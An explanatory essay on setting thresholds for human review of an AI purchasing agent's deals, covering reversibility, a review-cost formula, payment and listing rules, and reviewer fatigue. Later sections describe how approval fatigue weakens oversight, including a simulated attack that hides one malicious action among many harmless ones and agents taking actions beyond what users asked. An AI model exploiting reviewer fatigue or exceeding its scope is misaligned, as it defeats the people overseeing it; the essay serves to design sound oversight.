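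One remedy is to work out, before a deal closes, how it could be reversed. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing harm by agents that use software tools, produces the sequence of steps that would reverse an action, so that a person can inspect it before approving. A firm could similarly require each deal to come with the cancellation clause, the deadline for using it, the cost of cancelling, and the name of the person who will check the goods before that deadline. *Can You Undo It?* also calls for a verified recovery path, because in its tests some restorations depended on the browser, even in software. A firm could check that a supplier's cancellation address works on a small order, such as one for $200, before relying on it for a larger one.

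### Contract terms that allow exit

The firm can also make a deal more reversible by changing its terms. Four kinds of term are common:

| Term | How it helps | What the counterparty may want in return |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience, a right to end the contract without proving that the other side broke it | Removes the need for consent and avoids paying for the rest of the contract | A higher price, a cancellation fee or longer notice |
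| Cooling-off period, a few days in which the buyer may withdraw | Allows a nearly full recovery, but only for those days | A later delivery date, so that it need not start work at once |
| Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods pass agreed checks | Makes it easier to recover the money if the seller is dishonest or bankrupt | A contribution to the fee, or a higher price for waiting |
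| Staged commitment, a small first order with an option to buy more | Reduces the value at risk at each stage | A smaller volume discount |

The US government puts a termination for convenience clause in most of its contracts. If it ends a contract early under this clause, the contractor can usually recover its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest. Private firms have to bargain for this right, and the supplier may ask for the same in return. The supplier could then walk away too, perhaps just when market prices have risen and the firm needs the contract most.

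The law gives some buyers a cooling-off period that they don't have to negotiate. Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, with exceptions such as goods made to the buyer's specifications. A manufacturer buying parts is not a consumer, so it should not count on such rights unless the contract includes them.

The amount a firm should pay for a return clause depends on how often it would use the clause. Suppose 2% of deals like the one for motors go bad, and the firm could recover nothing without the clause. Each use of the clause then saves $44,000. If the firm always notices the problem in time to return the goods, the clause is worth 2% of $44,000, or $880 per deal. If it notices only half the time, the clause is worth $440. At $500, the clause is therefore a good bargain only if the firm checks its deliveries. The agent can ask for prices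 with and without the clause, which most buyers don't have time to do for a routine order.

An agent may give up good exit terms to get a better price, which is a normal concession. Walmart's chatbot could offer suppliers a longer notice period, but Walmart's staff had chosen that trade in advance. An agent that nobody has told to value a notice period might give it up for a 1% discount, and the deal would look like a success in any report that shows only prices. The standing rule should state the worst exit terms that the agent may accept.

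What happens if nobody acts also matters. A staged order limits the loss from bad motors if the second batch arrives only after somebody confirms that the first one works. If the second batch arrives unless somebody objects, the firm is again relying on a person to notice the problem in time, as it is with escrow that pays the seller automatically after ten days.

### What cancellation cannot restore

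A full refund can still leave a firm worse off than before the deal. The firm may have turned down another supplier to take the deal for motors, and that supplier may have since sold its capacity to a competitor. The firm then gets its $50,000 back but has no motors. Cancelling one deal may also be easy even if cancelling fifty similar ones at once would leave the firm with nobody to buy from.

Other people will also have made plans that depend on the deal. The supplier may have bought a machine for the contract, and the firm may have promised its own customers delivery by spring. *Can You Undo It?* lists protecting later work among the requirements for a sound claim of reversibility. Contracts usually get harder to leave over time, so a label of "reversible" needs a date. Suppose that after three months the illustrative firm could recover only 40% of the value at risk, at a cost of $8,000.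 Even if someone were certain to notice the problem, the unrecovered loss would have risen from $6,000 to $38,000.

Disclosing a secret is the hardest action to undo. *Revisable by Design* separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. A developer can always remove information from the agent's context, the text it is working from, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. If the agent has told a supplier that the firm will run out of motors in three weeks, deleting the conversation on the firm's side does not make the supplier forget. A confidentiality agreement may let the firm claim damages if the supplier passes the secret on, but the supplier can still use it in the next round of bargaining.

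Human approval of the finished deal comes too late to stop the agent from revealing sensitive information during the negotiation. The firm could refuse the contract, but the other side would still know its deadline. The firm has to decide before negotiations start what the agent may reveal, and preferably give it no access to the rest.

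## Where to draw the line between automatic closing and human review

Human approval can stop a bad contract from becoming binding, but every review has a cost, and most routine deals are good. A firm therefore has to decide how large a possible loss must be to justify a review.

### The review formula

In the example of the manufacturer with 1,000 deals a week, let p be the chance that a given deal has a serious defect, such as the wrong product or a clause the firm would never have accepted, and let U be the loss the firm can't recover if the defective deal closes. If nobody reviews the deal, the firm's expected loss is pU.

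A review prevents only part of that loss. The reviewer catches a serious defect with probability d, so the firm still expects to lose p(1 − d)U. It also pays c, the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. Review is the cheaper choice when

pU > c + p(1 − d)U.

Subtracting p(1 − d)U from both sides leaves

p × d × U > c.

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Dividing both sides by p × d turns the rule into a threshold, so that the firm reviews any deal whose U is more than c/(pd). Suppose that 2% of deals have a serious defect, that reviewers catch 60% of those, and that a review costs $120 ($80 for an hour of a buyer's time and $40 for a day's delay). The line is then $120/(0.02 × 0.6), or $10,000. Changing one of these illustrative figures at a time moves it a long way:

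| Situation | p | d | c | Review if U is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 0.6 | $120 | $10,000 |
| The agent makes fewer serious mistakes | 0.5% | 0.6 | $120 | $40,000 |
| The reviewer catches half as many defects | 2% | 0.3 | $120 | $20,000 |
| The supplier may withdraw its offer during the delay | 2% | 0.6 | $220 | $18,333 |

In the third row, the firm sends fewer deals to people because worse reviewers prevent less loss for the same cost. On a $15,000 deal, a $120 review prevents $180 of expected loss if the better reviewer does it, but only $90 if the worse one does. Usually the firm should try to raise d before it moves the line. Since people in Project Deal did not notice worse prices, showing the buyer what other suppliers charge might help more than a second reading.

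The line applies to the unrecovered loss (U), not to the price. If the line is $10,000, the $50,000 order for motors needs approval when the chance of noticing the problem in time is one in two, because U is $28,000. If somebody is certain to notice in time, U is $6,000 and the order doesn't need approval.

So the firm could instead make someone responsible for checking the motors when they arrive. With approval beforehand and no such check, the firm expects to pay $120 per deal for the review and lose $224 to defects the reviewer misses, a total of $344. With a reliable check on delivery and no approval, it expects to lose $120 plus the cost of the check. The check is therefore better if it costs less than $224.

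The formula leaves out the loss from good deals that reviewers wrongly refuse. If they refuse 1% of good deals, each worth $2,000 to the firm, the cost of a review rises by about $20 and the line moves to about $11,600. This adjustment is small, but it would be much larger for a reviewer who refuses anything unfamiliar.

### Chow's reject option

Computer scientists worked out a similar rule for machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* is about machines that can "reject" a character, leaving it for a person to classify. Suppose correcting a misread character costs $10 and having a clerk read one costs 50 cents. The machine should then reject any character it has more than a 5% chance of misreading. For example, if it is only 90% sure that a character is a B, it should ask the clerk.

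Closing a deal automatically corresponds to recording the B. Rearranging the review formula shows that the firm should refer the deal to a person when p is greater than c/(dU). With d and c as before, this cutoff is 2% when U is $10,000. The cutoff has the extra factor d because a reviewer may miss the defect, whereas the clerk in the character example always reads correctly.

The harm from an error also varies more among deals than among characters. Misreading any character may do about the same harm, so one cutoff for the chance of error works for all of them, but deals need different cutoffs. If an agent is 99% sure a deal is sound, the chance of error is 1%. The agent should close the deal if U is $1,000, where the cutoff is 20%, but refer it if U is $50,000, where the cutoff is 0.4%. "Ask me when you are unsure" is therefore a poor instruction for a negotiating agent unless the firm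 also specifies how much is at stake.

Chow's rule also assumes that the machine's estimate of its chance of error is accurate. An agent may report 99% confidence in a group of deals when 5% of them are defective, so the firm should check the reported figures against a sample of finished deals before relying on them.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied this kind of rule to AI agents that write and run code. Software gave each proposed action a risk score, and any action at or above a threshold went to a person. Turan treated letting the most dangerous kind of action through as 50 times as bad as interrupting someone over a safe one. Under that weighting, a person should see any action with more than a 2% chance of being in the most dangerous class. When Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to people.

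This result shows that automation saves little when mistakes are very expensive and the risk score is poor at separating good cases from bad ones. In this test, the software could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one. A stronger model improved the results only modestly. The result doesn't predict how routine supply orders would fare, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases and put 31 of the 125 in the most dangerous class.

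Turan also had a language model label the same actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers might differ less, or more. But a firm cannot estimate p until it has written down what counts as a serious defect, because a cautious buyer and a pragmatic one could read the same contracts and report very different rates. Approval fatigue also means that d is not fixed.

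### A fixed rule for the largest deals

Even with a clear definition, p is hard to measure. Suppose the illustrative firm rereads 200 randomly chosen orders of one kind and finds four serious defects. Its best estimate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%. The line could therefore be anywhere from $40,000 down to $4,000.

Uncertainty about p costs the firm little on deals near the line. When U is $10,000, skipping the review costs $180 on average if p is really 5%, and an unneeded review wastes $90 if p is really 0.5%. When U is $1 million, an unneeded review still wastes at most $120, but skipping a needed one costs nearly $30,000 if p is 5%.

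Under the formula, a deal of that size should close automatically only if p is below one in 5,000. To be 95% confident of that, the firm would need to have closed about 15,000 similar deals without finding a serious defect. Hardly any firms sign that many million-dollar contracts, and the ones they do sign differ from one another. Having a person review every such deal is much easier.

Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a firm could not survive. A 2% chance of losing $100,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $20 million both have an expected loss of $2,000, but a firm with $5 million of capital would survive the first loss and go bankrupt after the second. Checking past deals would probably not reveal the second risk, since a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing no example of a defect that occurs once in 10,000 deals. Nagaraj and Lee's result about prevention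 concerns organisations that want to limit their worst outcomes as well as their average loss.

A firm therefore needs a ceiling above which a person approves every deal, whatever the agent's record. The firm can't get this ceiling from the formula, because the ceiling depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. The illustrative firm might choose $250,000, which is 5% of its $5 million in capital, and add a short list of terms that always need approval, such as uncapped liability.

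A firm can use a similar calculation to decide when a deal needs more than one approver. Suppose a meeting of several managers costs $3,000 and catches half of the defects that the first reviewer misses. With p at 2% and d at 0.6, the meeting prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 × U, so it is worth holding when U is above $750,000. The firm may still want a meeting about a smaller deal that could bankrupt it. If the managers all read the same summary, they are likely to miss the same things, so the firm should use an estimate lower than one half.

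### A limit that depends on the fraud rate

European payment rules link automatic approval to measured error. When people in the European Union pay online, their bank must normally check their identity in two independent ways, for example with a registered phone and a fingerprint. Because this check, called strong customer authentication, interrupts the purchase, Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets payment providers skip it in certain cases.

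One exemption allows online payments of up to €30 without an identity check. The provider must also cap the payments made since the last check, either at €100 in total or at five payments. This cap limits how much a thief can take through a series of small payments.

A second exemption allows larger payments if the provider keeps fraud low. The limits in the 2018 regulation are:

| Largest payment exempt from the check | Highest allowed fraud rate, cards | Highest allowed fraud rate, transfers |
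|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Multiplying each limit by its fraud rate gives an expected loss of 13, 15 and 5 cents for the largest exempt card payments. These figures are rough because the fraud rate is an average over online payments of all sizes. Much like the review formula, the table requires the provider to show a lower chance of error as the value at risk rises. Even if its average fraud rate is low, the provider must also look at each payment for warning signs, such as unusual spending or evidence of malware, and run the identity check if it finds any.

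Providers calculate the fraud rate every quarter. A provider whose rate is above the allowed rate for two quarters in a row must stop using that exemption, even if its staff have good reasons to think the latest frauds were unusual. It may resume only after a quarter at or below the allowed rate.

The illustrative firm could adopt a similar schedule, with automatic closing for a U of up to $40,000 if its measured defect rate is at most 0.5%, up to $10,000 if the rate is at most 2%, and up to $4,000 if it is at most 5%. It would have to decide how quickly to react to a bad result. If the true rate is exactly 2%, a random sample of 200 deals will contain more than four defects over a third of the time by chance. Requiring two bad samples in a row cuts false alarms to about 14%. But 26,000 deals would pass through the system in two quarters, so the firm should probably sample every month. It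 should also start a new count whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because the old record describes a different agent.

Fraud is easier to count than bad deals because cardholders report payments they did not make. Nobody complains about a discount they never knew they could have had, so the firm has to pay somebody to read a sample of the deals.

The payment rules also give banks a reason to be careful about skipping strong authentication, because their customers then generally don't bear the loss from a fraudulent payment. A firm could copy this by charging losses from automatic deals to the department that asked for automatic closing.

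In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a regulation to replace much of the directive these rules are based on. The amounts may therefore change, and a payment provider should check them against the rules now in force.

### Punjab: fewer approvals for routine purchases

The formula can help decide where to put the line, but it is better to see what happens when an organisation moves one. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested this in a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, reported in *The allocation of authority in organizations*. Procurement officers in the province buy ordinary goods for public offices, and monitors in a separate office normally have to approve the paperwork before the government pays.

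The experiment covered about 600 officers in 26 districts. The researchers randomly assigned officers to receive more authority, a bonus for good performance, both, or neither (the control group). Officers with more authority had cash they could spend without the monitor's prior approval, and the monitor could demand only the documents on a fixed list. To compare prices fairly, the researchers recorded exactly what each officer bought, since a cheaper ream of paper may be lower quality.

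Officers with more authority paid 9% less on average, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where monitors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but helped where monitors approved purchases promptly.

In the formula, c was probably much higher than the salary of the person checking the forms, because a supplier that expects to wait months for its money will charge more or refuse to sell to the government. Approval also did less good than its designers presumably hoped, because a monitor who checks that every document is present may not notice that the price is too high. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, concludes that in many places checking before payment "is probably doing more harm than good" and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

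The study is weaker evidence about the role of monitors, because the researchers randomly assigned authority to officers but could not randomly assign slow or prompt monitors. Districts with slow monitors may differ in other ways. The purchases were also simple and fairly small, so the result does not support letting officers make large or complex purchases without approval.

The effect of delay carries over to AI agents. It probably matters even more for them, because waiting three days for a signature adds a lot to a negotiation that took ten minutes, and a supplier can raise its price to cover the wait, as in Punjab. The effect on motivation carries over less easily. Officers with more authority spent more time on procurement, perhaps because their effort was no longer wasted, but there is little reason to expect an AI agent to bargain harder because the firm has stopped checking its deals.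 The firm would save the cost of the delay, but it should not count on the full 9%.

### Shareholder votes on large acquisitions

Company takeovers provide evidence from the other end of the scale. Until July 2024, a company with a premium listing in London needed its shareholders' approval to make a large acquisition. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016) studied the effects of this requirement in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*

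The rule compared the target with the buyer by assets, profits, gross capital (which includes debt), and the offer price as a share of the buyer's market value. If any ratio was above 25%, the deal was a Class 1 transaction and needed a vote. If the highest ratio was between 5% and 25%, it was Class 2, and the board could decide alone. For example, a company worth £1 billion that offered £200 million for a rival would have a price ratio of 20%, but it would still need a vote if the rival's assets came to 30% of its own.

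Evidence from the United States is much less useful, because managers there can often avoid a vote. New York Stock Exchange rules require one when a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares, whatever it is buying. When the American food company Kraft was bidding for Cadbury in 2010, Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected to the price. Kraft changed its financing for the bid, and the vote was no longer necessary. If managers put only their good deals to a vote, those deals will look better even if voting has no effect. In Britain, the requirement for a vote depended on the size of the target, which managers could not easily change.

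Becht and colleagues randomly sampled half of the acquisitions by London-listed non-financial companies between 1992 and 2010. After exclusions, they had 1,264 announced deals, 383 of them Class 1. They measured each buyer's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price over the three days around the announcement, minus the change in the market. In the table, deals near the line are those with an offer price between 15% and 35% of the buyer's market value.

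| Measure | Class 1 (vote) | Class 2 (no vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Average abnormal return, all completed deals | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Average gain or loss per deal, in 2011 dollars | +$41.2 million | −$3.9 million |
| Average abnormal return, deals near the line | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Average premium paid for listed targets, deals near the line | 33.3% | 52.5% |

In total, shareholders of Class 1 buyers gained $13.6 billion and shareholders of Class 2 buyers lost $3 billion. Yet shareholders approved every Class 1 deal that reached a vote.

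Becht and colleagues explain this as deterrence. A chief executive who knows that a vote is coming offers less, or leaves the bidding when the price gets too high. They found no case in which managers withdrew a bid because their own shareholders opposed it. Of the 20 Class 1 bids that buyers withdrew, 16 failed because a rival offered more, and in 14 of those the rival was not subject to the same voting rule.

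A 2010 deal shows how shareholder pressure works before a vote. When the insurer Prudential announced it would buy AIG's Asian life-insurance business, its shares fell 22% relative to the market in two days. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the deal, and a hedge fund criticised it publicly. Prudential's chief executive then tried to get a lower price, AIG refused, and the deal collapsed without a vote.

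To separate the effect of the vote from the effect of size, the researchers combined the four ratios into one number, the highest ratio minus 25%. Returns jumped at zero on this scale, as they should if voting matters. They did not jump at false thresholds five points to either side, and the kinds of deals and buyers were similar just above and just below the line. If managers had been manipulating the ratios, deals would have piled up just under 25%, but they did not.

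The most precise test has the smallest sample, only 174 deals, because data for some of the ratios were often missing. The regulator could also adjust the ratios, and in 29 cases the actual class differed from the one the researchers had calculated, so they used a statistical method that allows for such mismatches. The evidence on premiums is even weaker. The gap between 33.3% and 52.5% is significant only at the 10% level, and across all listed targets the median premium was higher in Class 1 deals.

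Besides holding a shareholder vote, the buyer in a Class 1 deal had to send its shareholders a detailed document explaining the deal, which the regulator had to approve first. Some of the benefit may have come from writing this document, or from investors having more to read. The study also cannot separate these effects from the effect of the vote, because the 25% line triggered all the requirements together. This is a reason for a firm with an AI agent to make the agent explain each large deal in writing, even if the approver almost always agrees.

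The returns also measure what investors expected within three days, not how the acquisition turned out. And when a buyer pays less, the target's owners receive less. Becht and colleagues acknowledge that their results show little about the effect on society as a whole. This limitation is serious for a regulator, but less so for a firm that only wants to know whether approval protects its own money.

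### Britain drops the vote

The UK has abolished most of these votes. Simmons & Simmons' *New UK Listing Rules* (2025) says that, since 29 July 2024, a significant transaction needs shareholder approval only if it is a reverse takeover, broadly one where the target is larger than the buyer or the deal fundamentally changes the buyer. A deal that reaches 25% on any test now requires an announcement with prescribed content. According to *UK Listing Rules Update*, the new rules also dropped the profits test and widened the definition of ordinary business, which is exempt.

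The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, wanted to attract more companies to London. Its *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* (2024) describes the aim as removing "frictions to growth" while keeping an emphasis on disclosure. Norton Rose Fulbright's *What will the new UK listing regime mean for M&A?* points out that the vote could also put British buyers at a disadvantage in an auction, because a seller may prefer a bidder whose offer doesn't depend on a meeting several weeks away. The 14 contests lost to bidders without such a rule are consistent with this. But losing an auction harms the buyer only if the price was worth paying, and Becht and colleagues argue that the vote kept chief executives from paying too much.

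The FCA expected investors to engage more directly with companies on strategy and the choice of directors. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the FCA also argued that the absence of such shareholder votes abroad had evidently not put investors off, since 77% of UK asset managers' allocations in 2021 were in entities outside the UK. This shows that investors will buy shares without the vote, but they may still have valued it, since people buy foreign shares for many other reasons.

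Some investors strongly disagreed with the reform. Board Agenda's *London listing reforms to go ahead amid criticism* (2024) reports that members of the International Corporate Governance Network had called for a halt to it. Sustainable Investor's *The FCA's Big Listings Gamble* describes fears of lower governance standards and reports that the FCA conceded the new rules would allow greater risk.

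It is too early to tell who was right, because the study was about acquisitions and *UK Listing Rules Update* notes that most of the significant transactions in the first year or so were disposals. Clifford Chance's *The new UK listing rules* (2025) found that companies still consult selected investors in confidence before a deal, even when no vote is necessary. It also found evidence that, now that an effective cap of 1% has gone, companies are paying larger break fees, which they owe if they abandon a deal. Larger fees make it more expensive to back out, so companies may be giving up some reversibility in the same deals that no longer need a vote.

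### Reading a low refusal rate

Reviews may be useful even if a firm's buyers refused none of the last 500 deals the agent sent them. In the British votes, shareholders refused nothing, but the prospect of a vote seems to have changed what managers brought to them. The review formula leaves this effect out because it counts only the defects that a reviewer catches.

But an AI agent may not respond to the prospect of review as a chief executive does. Polo, Becht and Rossi (2019), in a later article on the same votes, say that top managers would view a defeat as a strong vote of no confidence. An agent has no job to lose, so it will take the approver's wishes into account only if someone puts them in its instructions or uses refused deals to adjust how it negotiates. If nobody does either, 500 approvals in a row probably mean that the deals were good or that nobody was reading them.

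The prospect of review may still help the firm by changing how the counterparty negotiates. Becht and colleagues suggest that the vote strengthened buyers in negotiations, because the target's owners knew that the chief executive could not agree to a higher price without it. An agent can likewise tell a supplier, truthfully, that any price above $40 a unit needs a human buyer's approval, which will take three days. A supplier that wants a quick sale may then settle for $39.

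The firm can test these effects on its own deals. For deals with a U between $8,000 and $12,000, it could choose at random which go to a buyer and which close automatically, and tell the agent which kind it is handling before bargaining starts. If the line belongs near $10,000, the test costs very little, because review and automatic closing are about equally good there. With 100 such deals a week, the firm would have 1,000 of each kind after 20 weeks.

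If the firm's estimates are right, it should find about 20 serious defects among the deals that closed automatically and eight among those that a buyer had reviewed. Rereading all 2,000 contracts at an hour each would take one buyer about a year. Using software to compare the two groups' prices would be much cheaper, so the firm could start there and reread only a sample of the contracts.

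## Budgeting the time of human reviewers

The review formula can justify more reviews than a firm's buyers have time to do. Suppose two buyers at the illustrative firm each spend 30 hours a week reviewing the agent's deals. They have 3.6 minutes per deal if they review all 1,000 of the week's deals, or 45 minutes per deal if they review only 80. In 3.6 minutes, a buyer can check the supplier's name and the price but can hardly read a contract.

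### Why a full schedule fails

Even 80 reviews a week is too many, because deals arrive unevenly. Six may come in on Monday morning and none on Tuesday afternoon. Idle time on Tuesday doesn't shorten the wait on Monday, and a full schedule leaves no time to catch up.

Queueing theory shows how quickly the delay grows. If deals arrive at random for one reviewer, and reviews vary widely in length, the average wait before a review starts is

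wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × the average length of a review,

where ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. The wait is 4 review-lengths at a load of 80% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing. The table gives the waits in working hours for 45-minute reviews, first with a separate queue for each buyer and then with one queue that both share:

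| Load | Deals reviewed a week | Average wait, separate queues | Average wait, shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 64 | 3 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 72 | 6 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 95% | 76 | 14 hours 15 minutes | 7 hours |

The firm should therefore plan for about 64 deals a week. If every review took exactly 45 minutes, the waits in separate queues would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply near full load. Sharing a queue also shortens waits considerably, as long as either buyer can handle any deal.

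The firm has some control over when deals arrive for review, unlike a hospital with its patients. An agent that finishes 30 negotiations overnight will fill the queue before the reviewers start work, so the firm could have it spread its larger negotiations over the week.

### What one more review is worth

With the earlier defect rate of 2% and catch rate (d) of 60%, a $120 review prevents an expected loss of 1.2% of U and pays for itself when U is above $10,000. (The hour of buyer's time in the $120 now consists of 45 minutes for the reviewer and 15 for the colleague who ordered the goods and has to answer questions.)

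Suppose 200 of the week's 1,000 deals are above that line. The firm has only 64 slots, so it should review the 64 deals with the highest expected benefit from review. If the 64th deal has a U of $25,000, reviewing it prevents an expected loss of $300 at a cost of $120. The next deal is presumably almost as large, so one more slot would be worth about $180 to the firm after the cost of the review, which economists call the slot's shadow price. The shortage of slots raises the line from $10,000 to $25,000, and 136 deals a week close automatically even though reviewing them would be worth the cost.

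The firm can't wait until the end of the week to rank its deals, so it would set the threshold for human approval based on recent weeks' deals and adjust it when the queue gets too long or too short. It would reserve reviewers' time first for deals that always need approval, such as those with uncapped liability. If there are more of these than usual, the threshold for all other deals has to rise.

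Ranking by U alone works only if the deals are equally likely to be defective and take equally long to review. Otherwise the firm should rank deals by the expected loss prevented per minute of review. Two 20-minute reviews that each prevent $240 of expected loss are a better use of time than one 45-minute review that prevents $300.

This approach leaves 936 deals unread, but it can prevent more expected loss than skimming all 1,000. Suppose the 64 largest deals have an average U of $60,000 and the others an average of $4,000. Careful reviews of the 64 prevent about $46,000 of expected loss a week. To match that, a buyer skimming every deal would have to catch 30% of the defects, half the careful reviewer's rate, in less than a tenth of the time per deal. That seems unlikely for defects in a clause on page 14, though a buyer might catch that share of wrong quantities.

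If the buyers have separate queues, filling the idle slots would cost more than it saves. Going from 64 reviews a week to 76 would make each deal wait almost two working days longer. At $40 per deal per day, that delay would cost $4,800 a week on the original 64 deals, while the 12 extra reviews would prevent at most $3,600 of expected loss. With a shared queue, the cost and benefit are much closer, so the firm might book a few more than 64 reviews if reviewers stay equally careful.

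### Evidence on approval fatigue

People often dismiss or approve most of the requests they see. In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites research in which web users clicked through more than 90% of a common kind of browser warning. It also reports that 15 of 21 AI agent products ask users to approve actions as the agent works.

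Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe, just as a doctor may have a good reason to override an alert. Measuring scrutiny requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

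Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, and recorded whether each tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, the "auto mode" that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It missed only six that a tester caught, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

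Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a buyer spending the firm's money. Unless Anthropic chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, some of the decline may be due to differences between testers who get through 50 prompts and those who don't. Still, the catch rate was only 17% among people who had seen few prompts, which is a reason not to assume that d starts near 1.

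Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well understate this. But about three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

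Sending reviewers fewer requests may not be enough to make them check each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw about 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

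One reason may be that they had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions without making them easier. The gap between 40% and 67% may not come entirely from the rules, because Yan assigned some people to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment had ended, and each person's rules affected which actions they saw. Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but seems harmless. Without that action, the group that decided on everything approved 32%.

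With only 18 requests, fatigue probably doesn't explain these approvals. The content of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often approval works. But a buyer who sees only "Approve contract 4471?" is in much the same position as the users in those 31 cases.

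Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because users who reject a plan may be refining one they mostly like. Still, the gap is a reason for the illustrative firm to spend some reviewer time on the agent's plans before bargaining starts. An hour spent reviewing the target price and permitted concessions for packaging could improve 50 contracts, compared with one for an hour spent on a finished contract.

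### Turan's simulation of a tired reviewer

If scrutiny declines with load, sending more actions to people could make a system less safe. Turan simulated this with the set of 125 actions by coding agents described earlier. The simulated reviewer catches everything at first, then becomes less reliable after C reviews. On review number n, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

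If C is 25, for example, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, loses two percentage points with each one after that, and from the 65th onwards catches only one dangerous action in five. A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways. The software may let it run automatically, or it may send it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Turan varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and looked for the safest setting:

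| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Safest share to send to a person | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if a person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending everything to a person is less safe than sending only some of it. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the result describes a plausible model, not real reviewers. The simulated reviewer differs from Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. It also never recovers during the run, while a real reviewer can take a break.

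The mechanism doesn't depend on this curve. Suppose the illustrative firm goes from 64 reviews a week to 80, and the extra work lowers d from 0.6 to 0.5 for every deal. If the 16 added deals have an average U of $24,000, reviewing them prevents $3,840 of expected loss. But the buyers miss more defects in the original 64, which adds $7,680 of expected loss. In this example, the extra reviews increase total expected loss if d falls below about 0.55. A firm therefore needs to know how quickly its reviewers' accuracy drops as they review more deals, which it can't learn from Turan.

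Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker used roughly 100. A supplier's agent could similarly propose dozens of small, odd changes to standard terms, each of which needs a person's approval, and put the one that matters near the end. The firm's own agent could reject all departures from the template by default, so that the supplier has to argue for the few it really wants.

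### Limits on each reviewer's load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk tier and period. It does not suggest a number, and one from programming would not transfer easily to contracts, because a permission prompt may take seconds to review and a contract takes 45 minutes. The report lists measurements that can reveal overload, such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent per item, and the share of planted errors caught.

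Planted errors are especially useful to the illustrative firm because real ones are rare. Among 64 deals a week, only one or two will have a serious defect, and nobody knows about the ones the buyers miss. Suppose the firm adds three test contracts with known defects to the queue each week. If the buyers catch 36 of the 60 added over 20 weeks, their catch rate, d, is probably between about 0.48 and 0.72. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a catch rate of 0.6 from 0.3, but not from 0.5.

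The tests take up review slots that could have gone to real deals. Each slot would have prevented around $300 in losses, so the tests cost the firm about $900 a week. The firm could save money by testing only in quiet hours, but then it would be testing its buyers when they are fresh. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch when they have enough time. A large gap would point to overload, while low scores both times would suggest that the buyers need better information or training.

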